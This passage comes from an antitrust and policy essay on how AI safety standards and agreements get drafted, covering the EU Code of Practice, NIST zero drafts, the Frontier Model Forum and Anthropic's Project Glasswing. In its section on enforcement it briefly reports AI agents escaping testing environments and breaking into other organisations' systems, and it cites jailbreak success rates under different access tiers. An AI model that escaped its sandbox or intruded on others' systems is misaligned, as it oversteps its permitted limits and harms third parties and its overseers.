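One of Simcoe's findings fits this argument poorly. The gap between standards and other documents was about five months wider when an author came from a university or non-profit, though such authors presumably had less to gain commercially. Simcoe suggests that they had less to offer in return for support, since they could not license patents to a company or back its proposal in another group. When he compared documents from the same group, the difference shrank to three months and was no longer statistically significant. These authors were also promoting their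 own proposals, not drafting for everyone. Still, a neutral author does not guarantee a quick agreement, and a drafter with nothing to trade may need some other source of influence, such as a government that will act if the companies don't.

A neutral draft also helps little if a company prefers no standard at all. The American carmakers allegedly wanted to delay pollution controls, so waiting would have benefited them. Farrell and Simcoe's model excludes such companies by assuming that everyone prefers either proposal to the status quo. An AI developer that would fail any reasonable safety test may also prefer to have no standard.

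### What the wait is good for

Waiting for one company to concede can improve a standard when the companies know more about their own proposals than anyone else does. A company with a weak proposal gains less by winning and can expect to benefit more from its rival's, so it concedes earlier. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, if the qualities of the two proposals are unrelated and nobody cuts the wait short, the better one always wins, whereas a coin toss would choose the worse one half the time.

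They find that a neutral party can often do better than either method by letting the companies wait for a while and then choosing at random from the remaining proposals. The neutral party should keep waiting as long as the average quality of those proposals is more than 1 + v times the quality of the weakest, where v is (a − b)/b, the winner's advantage relative to the loser's payoff.

For example, suppose a proposal's quality is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the payoffs are 6 and 4 times the winning proposal's quality. The neutral party should step in after about 17 months, by which time every proposal with a quality below 0.5 has dropped out. If the stakes are reduced, with multipliers of 5.5 and 4.5, it should step in at almost the same time, but by then every proposal with a quality below 0.69 has dropped out.

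A drafter who writes the whole text on the first day gives up this screening. It can do better than a coin toss by reading both proposals and asking questions, but it may miss a flaw that the companies' engineers know about. The companies also have less reason to develop good proposals, since neither company's version will be adopted. The drafter can learn some of what the engineers know by publishing the text early and asking for criticism.

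The screening may not work well in practice, because a company's willingness to wait depends on more than the quality of its proposal. Farrell and Simcoe note that small firms often need a standard more urgently than large ones, so a long wait may favour the large firms' proposals. For example, a start-up with eight months of cash left may accept a larger rival's test even if its own is better.

### Europe's late AI standards

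In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the Commission has approved such a standard, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The organisations' joint committee, JTC 21, was supposed to finish the work by August 2025, but that April Euronews (2025) reported that it would need until 2026.

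More than 300 experts from 24 countries came to JTC 21's meeting in Norway in May 2025, and more than 1,000 others worked in national committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. Slides in a 2025 working paper of the Council of the EU attribute the delay to the standards' technical complexity, the time it takes to build consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard.

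None of this proves that companies were holding out for texts that favoured them. JTC 21 has no equivalent of the IETF's informational documents, which can be used to distinguish commercial conflict from ordinary slowness. Companies could still have a lot at stake, because a company whose existing procedures match the standard will have less to change.

The boards of CEN and CENELEC took several steps to speed up the work. On 30 September 2025 they postponed new projects that the Commission had not asked for, the trade union confederation ETUC (2025) reported. Two weeks later they adopted an exceptional package, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups could then comment before a public enquiry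 open to all national members and stakeholders. If the enquiry's result was positive, the boards would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

Skipping the vote saves time at the end of the process, which is also where the International Electrotechnical Commission saved time. The small drafting group is more promising because it addresses the stage at which rivals wait for each other. But its members come from the committee, so some may work for companies with a stake in the text. By contrast, independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus.

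The missed deadline of August 2025 also shows why a date alone may not make companies concede. Farrell and Simcoe note that if a deadline passes and nobody else makes the choice, the participants can start again. The Commission had hinted at a stronger threat in April 2025, when a spokesperson told Euronews that it might consider temporary alternatives to the standards. This could speed up agreement if companies expect the Commission's alternative to be worse for them than a rival's text, but it gives them another reason to wait if they expect it to be better.

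CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that JTC 21 had drafts at varying stages of maturity at its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, where the Commission pressed it to deliver the "long-overdue" standards. In May 2026 the European Commission's *General FAQ* still listed the first standards as expected that year. The target quarter began on 1 October 2026, so the committee could still meet its revised date, which is more than a year after the original one. Even if it does, the Commission has to review each standard before companies can rely on it for the legal presumption.

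### NIST's zero drafts

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, is trying something closer to neutral drafting. In March 2025 it began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", complete first texts that a standards body can use as a starting point. According to NIST, it first asks outsiders which topics matter most, then publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft and revises it. It submits the revised draft to a standards body, which puts it through the usual consensus process and will probably change it.

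Companies can send NIST their comments separately, so they don't need to negotiate with each other at this stage. The comments become part of the public record, so a smaller competitor or a customer can see what a large developer asked for, which they couldn't do if the developer had asked in a private meeting.

NIST chose two topics for the pilot: public documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing and evaluation. It released the first draft, on documentation, in July 2026 and accepted comments for the next revision until 16 September. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), the draft contains templates for describing models and datasets consistently, which could help organisations that lack the resources to design their own. The testing draft was still an outline at the end of July.

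There is no evidence yet that drafting a standard before it reaches a committee is faster. NIST took about 16 months to produce its first draft, and the standards body's own work adds to that time. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, by the project's lead, Dunietz, also treats the effect on speed as an open question. A fair test would compare the total time, from the choice of topic to the published standard, with that of similar standards that began inside a committee.

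Even a quick success would leave doubt about whether developers could agree as fast on harder subjects. A list of facts to publish about a model creates few winners and losers, so under the waiting-game model the delay should be short whoever writes it. The testing draft will set out a general framework and avoid specific methods, over which developers with different products are more likely to disagree. NIST has good reason to be cautious, because it considers some topics, such as how to explain a model's decisions, too immature to standardise. A committee that acts before companies have invested much in their own methods may agree faster, but it also knows less. For example, the designers of an early internet protocol gave addresses only 32 bits, which later proved too few.

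NIST's neutrality also has limits. It doesn't sell AI models, so it has no product to favour over those of OpenAI or Google. But NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) lists among its goals making the United States "preeminent" in AI standards and expanding American dominance in AI. Much of the work on these standards happens in an international committee, where a European or Chinese company may see a NIST draft as a rival's proposal. NIST could therefore be neutral enough to settle a dispute between two American developers and still face a waiting game abroad.

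## The EU Code of Practice and other agreements drafted by outsiders

NIST gives its drafts to a committee, where companies can rewrite them. In an externally planned agreement, someone who doesn't compete with the companies drafts the terms and keeps control of the text. Each company sees only the final version and accepts or refuses it separately. Ideally, rivals end up with a common rule without having bargained over it with each other. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most ambitious attempt at this in AI so far.

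### How thirteen experts drafted the Code

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, and the Code fills in much of the detail that the Act leaves open. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an official summary of the process, explains that the Commission's AI Office appointed the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had expressed interest. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal risk management, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

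Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, smaller companies, academics and campaign groups, joined the first meeting on 30 September 2024. They worked in four groups that met online to discuss each draft, and they had two weeks to comment in writing. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March. They had to consider the comments but didn't need the participants' consent, so no company could delay the text by refusing to compromise.

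Developers could also attend separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) says the chairs would ask guiding questions and the Chatham House rule would apply, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised the other participants high-level minutes.

The experts were supposed to finish by May 2025 but published the Code on 10 July, about nine months after their first meeting and three weeks before the AI Act's duties took effect. They were still much faster than the European standards committee JTC 21, which was already more than a year behind schedule. Their speed fits the model of delay as a waiting game, because the chairs could decide without waiting for one company to give way. But the comparison with JTC 21 is rough, since that committee is writing detailed standards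 for other parts of the Act.

### What the safety chapter requires

The Code has three chapters. Two, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks. That chapter names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

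A developer that signs this chapter first writes a framework describing how it will assess and limit these risks. For each model, it identifies the risks, tests for them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. It must normally have independent outsiders evaluate the model. It must also give the AI Office a report before putting the model on the market, and afterward it must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents. The first report on an incident is due within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days if it is a serious cybersecurity breach.

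According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the chapter also requires a developer to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements make it harder for a developer to leave risk management to one employee whom everyone else can ignore.

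The Code's most important feature for antitrust purposes is that each developer sets its own limits on acceptable risk. Two developers can both follow the Code, reach different conclusions about similar models and launch months apart. The Code sets no common release date or limit on model size, so it is much closer to a shared test method than to an output restraint.

### Who signed, and what signing brings

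The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, as the lawyer Khayat recounts.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act. Signatories can show that they comply by following the Code, and the European Commission concentrates on checking whether they follow it. Other companies have to show compliance another way, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps. The Commission warns them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

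The AI Act doesn't exempt signatories from antitrust law, though other statutes do exempt some kinds of agreement. If signatories used the Code as cover for fixing prices, Article 101 would still apply to them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Some went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. More than 30 others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data or discussed compliance informally with the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory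 Powers*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the office expected providers to have signed the Code by then or to be complying with its three chapters another way.

The first serious test involved two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed in July that AI agents had escaped their testing environments and broken into other organisations' systems. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

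In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. The Act may not cover these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* mentions experts who think the exemption applies, and a Commission official who thinks the Act can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market.

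Outsiders who draft good rules may still depend on the companies to report whether they comply. An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) complains that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

### Does outside drafting prevent collusion?

The case for agreements drafted by outsiders rests on four claims: the drafter has no stake in the result, the firms don't negotiate with each other, each firm decides separately, and the text is public. The Code only partly fits these claims.

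None of the experts had an AI model to sell, so they had no commercial reason to favour one developer's products in the rules, as James and Hardin had favoured McDonnell & Miller's boiler part. But the Commission also hired consultancies to support the drafting. In June 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman alleging that these consultancies had conflicts of interest, Euronews reported. The complaint isn't proof, but it shows why the interests of everyone who helps with the text need checking, as well as those of the chairs.

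The AI Office also had a stake that a declaration of interests wouldn't reveal. It would have been embarrassed if OpenAI and Google had both rejected the voluntary code, so there was pressure to ask for no more than the largest developers would accept.

The companies did not have to bargain with each other over the Code, because the chairs decided what went into it. But the workshops brought rival developers together to discuss rules that would affect all of them, and the minutes did not have to show who had asked for what. NIST avoids both problems by collecting separate written comments for the public record. Since signing, the companies have met in a Signatory Taskforce to discuss how to apply the Code. The AI Office chairs it, which should discourage talk of prices or release dates during meetings but not afterwards.

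Campaigners mostly complained about how much access the developers had to the drafters. According to Euronews, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used interviews and lobbying papers to argue that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports the two groups' finding that civil society groups could often respond only with emojis on an online platform. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) objected that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

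The Commission had announced from the start that developers would have extra workshops, because they would have to follow the Code. Meta's refusal to sign also suggests that lobbying didn't get the company everything it wanted. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some people praised the process as inclusive, but thought its speed and technical difficulty kept others from taking part.

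Lobbying an official drafter is different from colluding, but the result can be similar. Five developers might each tell the chairs privately that they will not sign if the Code requires an expensive test. If the chairs then remove the test, the developers get the weaker rule they might have negotiated among themselves, without having spoken to each other. Letting smaller rivals and customers see and answer these requests would help more than keeping the developers apart.

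There is better evidence that the companies decided separately. A day after publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI all said they were still studying the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. They then gave different answers. After Meta refused, Anthropic and Google announced that they would sign, so their decisions evidently did not depend on every large rival joining.

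The Code's text is public, as were its three drafts, so anyone can check it for a hidden restraint on competition. Such openness is less common than one might expect. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish a voluntary framework under which the American government reviews frontier models, and objected to running such a process confidentially. Outsiders can't tell whether a confidential framework also coordinates when developers release their models.

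The Code's text is public, but it doesn't show what companies do with it. Developers send their full safety reports to the AI Office and may publish only summaries, for good reasons such as not helping attackers. Publication also tells each developer what its rivals have promised. That does little harm when the promise is to test for weapons risks, but publishing a promise to wait until June would help developers monitor one another.

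### Hub-and-spoke conspiracies

Even if rivals deal only with an intermediary, a court may find that they have agreed with each other. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, the intermediary is the hub, its separate deals with the competitors are the spokes, and the understanding among the competitors is the rim. If there is a rim, the competitors have made a horizontal agreement, and the per se rule may apply even if they have never met. Otherwise, a court judges each deal separately, usually under the rule of reason.

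A classic American example is the Supreme Court's 1939 decision in *Interstate Circuit v. United States*. The manager of a chain of cinemas wrote to eight film distributors, demanding among other things that they stop supplying films to later-run cinemas that charged less than 25 cents in the evening. Each letter named all eight as recipients. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business to the others, but they could all expect to earn more if they all complied. The Court held that the distributors had formed an unlawful conspiracy because they knew the plan required joint action and went along with it.

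Toys "R" Us later persuaded toy makers not to sell warehouse clubs the same toys it sold. The makers wanted the clubs' business, so they agreed only on the understanding that their rivals would do the same. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the finding that the makers had entered a horizontal agreement. The hub can be liable too. In 2010 Apple signed separate e-book contracts with five publishers while telling them how many of the others had signed. Courts held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy, and it paid $450 million to settle the resulting claims.

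In Europe, a company may be found to have colluded even if it never replied to a proposal. In 2011 the administrator of Eturas, a Lithuanian booking system, sent travel agencies a message saying that it would cap online discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly or reporting it to the authorities. An outsider had drafted the cap without negotiating with the agencies, but that gave them little protection.

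The Code resembles these cases in that every developer received the same terms, knew that its rivals had received them too, and could read a public list of those who accepted. But the terms don't restrict prices or output, and each company had its own reason to sign. Suppose complying with the AI Act costs a developer €5 million a year if it follows the Code and €7 million if it complies another way. Signing then saves it €2 million a year whatever its rivals do.

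Suppose an auditor offers each developer a contract to delay its next model by three months. A developer that delayed alone would lose €50 million in sales to its competitors, but if all of them delayed, each would lose only €5 million and save €10 million by spreading its work over a longer period. No developer would sign unless it expected the others to. If the auditor had also told each developer that the others were considering the same contract, a court could infer the rim (the agreement among the developers) from these facts alone.

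### Promises that depend on rivals

The most direct way for a firm to avoid losing €50 million is to make its promise conditional on its rival making the same one. In the earlier example of two firms whose customers reward speed, each earned 10 if both tested their products, 6 if neither did, and 2 if it tested alone. A firm that promises unconditionally to test risks earning 2. With a conditional promise, it earns 10 if the rival agrees and 6 if the rival refuses, so signing can't leave it worse off.

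Cartels can use the same kind of conditional commitment. When customers rewarded safety, the firms earned 8 each by competing and 10 each if both stopped at the legal minimum. Each firm would lose nothing by signing an agreement that said "We will do no more than the law requires if you do the same", but customers would get less safe products.

A conditional promise also makes a prosecutor's job easier, because it puts in writing that each firm relied on the others. Prosecutors usually have to infer this from meetings and patterns of behaviour. The version of a pause that Felstead analysed has this weakness, since each developer promises an auditor to stop if a rival's model fails. Requiring every developer to join also gives each one a veto.

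Making the offer publicly can still create antitrust risk. Valassis, an American company that printed coupon inserts for newspapers, told investors in 2004 that it would stop competing for its main rival's customers if the rival left Valassis's customers alone, and would otherwise resume the price war. The Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis of inviting collusion, without claiming that the rival had accepted, and Valassis settled in 2006. An AI company that announces it will slow down if its competitors do takes a similar risk, though it could point out that it was discussing safety. It has more protection if it is asking the government for a law.

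Some conditions instead release a developer from its own safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A related kind of clause, the marginal-risk clause, lets a developer accept a danger that competing models already create if its own model would add little to it. These clauses don't require anyone else to agree, so they raise less of an antitrust problem, but they can let one careless developer lower safety throughout the industry. In July 2026 the AI Office told the Code's signatories that they could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

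A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by making its promise depend on something other than its rivals' promises. It can promise to stop if its own model fails an outside test, or to follow a rule once a law applies it to everyone. But stopping alone may put the developer at a disadvantage, and the law may take years, so developers are tempted to make promises that depend on their rivals' promises.

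### Pledges that governments brokered

Governments have also asked developers for voluntary pledges that are much shorter than the Code. In July 2023 the White House announced commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Their promises included outside security testing before release, protection for model weights, and ways to mark AI-generated content. The pledges set no thresholds and assigned nobody to check compliance.

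In May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises at a summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. This last promise can limit output, but each company set its own thresholds and did not make its promise conditional on the others' promises. Some had not published a framework by the deadline, and they faced no penalty.

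The pledges partly resemble the sugar refiners' code, under which each refiner chose its own price and all agreed to stick to the prices they had announced. A court would probably treat a joint promise to stick to safety thresholds more leniently, because the thresholds concern danger and need not affect price. It might be less lenient if the companies discussed how strict each threshold should be.

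Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Under the Accord, each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and prevent AI systems from unintentionally hacking others. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the Accord "deliberately light-touch" and doesn't identify its drafters.

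| Agreement | Who arranged the terms | How specific they are | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | The White House, with the companies | General promises | Nobody in particular |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The British and South Korean governments, with the companies | A framework by a fixed date, with thresholds that each company sets | Mainly the public, by reading the frameworks |
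| EU Code, 2025 | Independent experts whom the AI Office appointed | Detailed steps, reports and deadlines | The AI Office, with outside evaluators |
| White House Accord, 2026 | The White House and the companies; the drafters are unclear | Four layers of control, without thresholds | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees |

The Accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments in that it calls for an outside auditor. But a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and no law requires it to act on what the auditor finds.

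The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards and best practices. The Accord therefore leaves most of the details for competitors to write later, and those details are the part outsiders would have been most useful in drafting. The signatories could reduce the risk of collusion by inviting customers and smaller developers to these meetings, publishing their drafts and not discussing release plans.

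### California's SB 813

The Code relies on a public regulator to check compliance. California's SB 813, in the form that state senator Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025, would give this job to private organisations. The state's attorney general would approve these organisations for three years at a time, based on their plans for keeping risks acceptable, and they would then certify models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could use the certificate as a defence in court.

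That defence would benefit a developer even if no rival had one, so developers would have a reason to seek certification without relying on each other. Several organisations could also operate at once, so no single one could shut a developer out.

But with several certifiers, developers could look for the most lenient one, and certifiers that depend on fees might compete to be lenient. The attorney general could refuse to renew a certifier's approval, but perhaps only after a model it had certified had hurt someone. A single certifier would prevent developers from shopping around, but it would also hold every developer's confidential test results.

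## The Frontier Model Forum and Project Glasswing

Six frontier developers share confidential safety information through an organisation they fund, the Frontier Model Forum. In April 2026 one of them, Anthropic, started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to an AI model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell to everyone. In both, some competitors cooperate for security reasons while others are left out.

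### What the Frontier Model Forum is

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to its *Our mission*, the Forum is a non-profit that is funded by its members' fees and doesn't lobby. Representatives of the members sit on its board. In an earlier version of *Our mission*, the Forum promised a global advisory board with leaders from across the AI field, but the current version doesn't mention one.

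To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company slightly behind the leaders can qualify. The Forum's *Membership* also requires members to publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models, publish guidelines for managing them, support outside safety research and help fund the Forum for at least three years. Members must also have a safety review that can delay or suspend a launch. This condition is not an output restraint, because each company runs its own review and makes its own decision.

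The Forum publishes much of its other work, including reports on safety tests, safeguards and outside assessments. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) mentions a paper on an "emerging industry consensus" about when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Such a shared threshold is close to a minimum safety requirement, and the companies that helped develop it will have to meet it.

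The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that these three Forum members plan to launch a separate standards body by early 2027 without government oversight. The new body would lack the balance that American policy expects of a voluntary consensus body unless the companies give customers and smaller developers a real part in it.

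### The agreement to share warnings

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards). Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons or hacking without human direction.

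The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing safety and planning responses to incidents. Another is "safe development of models", which lets a company create training data to close a known safety gap. An engineer who learns how a rival trains its safeguards cannot forget it when working on the next product, so who receives the information matters at least as much as what the agreement permits.

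Members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, but it has not explained the rules in any of its three public updates on the agreement. Outsiders therefore can't check whether members may mention release plans. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director asked Congress for clear guidance on what antitrust law lets companies share, so the Forum's lawyers presumably still see some risk.

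Warning other developers about a capability of concern can reveal much more about a company's business than telling them about a jailbreak. If OpenAI warns them that one of its unreleased models can break into a bank's network, they also learn roughly how far ahead OpenAI is. OpenAI could reduce this problem by describing the capability and how to test for it without mentioning the model, though its rivals might still guess that such a model exists.

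Members can use information about threats to act together against another company. Meserole asked in particular for guidance on distillation, which means training one model on the output of a better one. He considers it a security threat when companies do it on a large scale without permission, because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. But a cheap copy also takes customers from the Forum's members. They can tell each other how to recognise distillation and decide separately which accounts to close. If they agree to cut off a particular company, that is a collective refusal to deal, or group boycott.

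### Who got Claude Mythos, and on what terms

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model.

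Partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Partners would share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic would publish what it had learned within 90 days.

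In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Ten days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, the successor model, and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. It restored Fable 5 worldwide about two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported, but at first restored Mythos 5 only for some American organisations.

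Since October, security teams have been able to apply for access through the Cyber Verification Program, which absorbed Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes its three tiers. Defense Access is for analysing attacks and vulnerabilities, and may be granted to small security firms and some individual researchers. Red Team Access adds authorised simulated attacks and is only for organisations. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids. Glasswing's members received it automatically, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet applicants.

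The tiers differ greatly in practice. In a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on hacking tasks, safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt when the user had no special access. Four attempts succeeded under Defense Access and 34 under Red Team Access.

### Singh's argument that Glasswing could be a cartel

Soon after the launch, Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Glasswing risked violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act. She considers the project a concerted action in which powerful companies share technical information privately, which could align their behaviour in the market. She also thinks it could count as a collective refusal to deal, because members can secure their products before their rivals can. For example, Google could fix its browser while competing browsers stayed vulnerable, and CrowdStrike had access that smaller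 security firms lacked.

The boycott claim requires an agreement to exclude someone. Each partner's agreement with Anthropic isn't enough, because American law lets a company acting alone choose its customers in most circumstances. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court limited the per se rule against boycotts to agreements among direct competitors. The Court had ruled against a clearer boycott in 1945. The Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, had rules that let members make it harder for their local competitors to join.

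Nothing public shows that Glasswing's partners had similar power. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the company worked closely with them, the security industry and the government before it added the 150 organisations, but this may have meant only technical advice. If CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had together asked Anthropic to keep out a smaller security firm, Singh's case would be much stronger. A court also can't infer an agreement among the partners from their separate contracts as easily as it can in a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, because each partner gained from using Mythos whether or not the others did. Each would probably have preferred to be the only one using it.

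Singh's argument is stronger when it concerns competition with the companies left out. CrowdStrike competes with smaller security firms, and a few months of extra security could win it customers. The head start may have mattered less for browsers, since several of Chrome's competitors use the same open-source code and can adopt Google's fixes.

It is harder to show that access was essential. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the per se rule did not apply to a buying cooperative of office-supply shops that had expelled a member, unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing. Other companies were developing models like Mythos. Meserole told Congress in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex hacking exercise set by the British government's AI Security Institute, and OpenAI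 had its own access programme for defenders. Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. A browser maker that had to wait that long might lose users, but it probably wouldn't have to leave the market.

The information-sharing claim is stronger, because the partners are expected to share information with each other, and some of them compete. As with the Sugar Institute's statistics, much depends on what they share and why. It would be harmless for partners to discuss how to check thousands of suspected flaws, but not for two security companies to compare the features they plan to build with Mythos. Anthropic didn't say in its launch announcement what information was off limits.

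Singh wanted the Justice Department to review the project and make sure partners didn't use Mythos to improve the products they sell. In August, however, Anthropic began working with its partners to build Mythos 5 into their security products, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Other security companies could register their interest, but those that already had Mythos had a head start in learning to use it. Anthropic also sells its own security scanner, so it now competes with some of the companies that depend on it for access to Mythos.

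The Forum fits the idea of a collective refusal better than Glasswing does. Its members compete directly, oversee it through their representatives, and have agreed that only members receive the warnings. An outside developer such as Mistral AI could remain vulnerable to a jailbreak that all six members had already blocked. The exclusion may still be lawful, since a group that exchanges ways to attack AI models needs some assurance that newcomers will keep them secret. The Forum also plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, which would weaken the objection.

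### The security case for restriction

Anyone who can use a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software can repair the flaw or exploit it. Releasing Mythos to everyone in April would have helped both attackers and defenders, and an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has fixed. Anthropic started with the companies that maintain the most widely used software, which gave them time to make repairs that also protect their customers.

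Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic says this is probably an undercount because it surveyed only some partners. Singh points out that in 2019 OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that little harm followed when it did release the model. She also mentions critics who saw the secrecy around Mythos as marketing. Although the vulnerability figures come from Anthropic, they make the marketing explanation hard to believe.

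But the danger doesn't justify every choice about who got access. Meserole expects AI-assisted attacks to especially hurt small, poorly funded operators in sectors such as water and healthcare, and the first group of partners included few organisations from those sectors. Such operators could also be helped without direct access to the model. By August, Anthropic was offering security scans in which Mythos 5 examined a customer's code and suggested repairs, but the customer could not give the model other instructions. A plaintiff could cite these scans as a less restrictive way to protect the public, though Anthropic might reply that it needed four months to make them safe.

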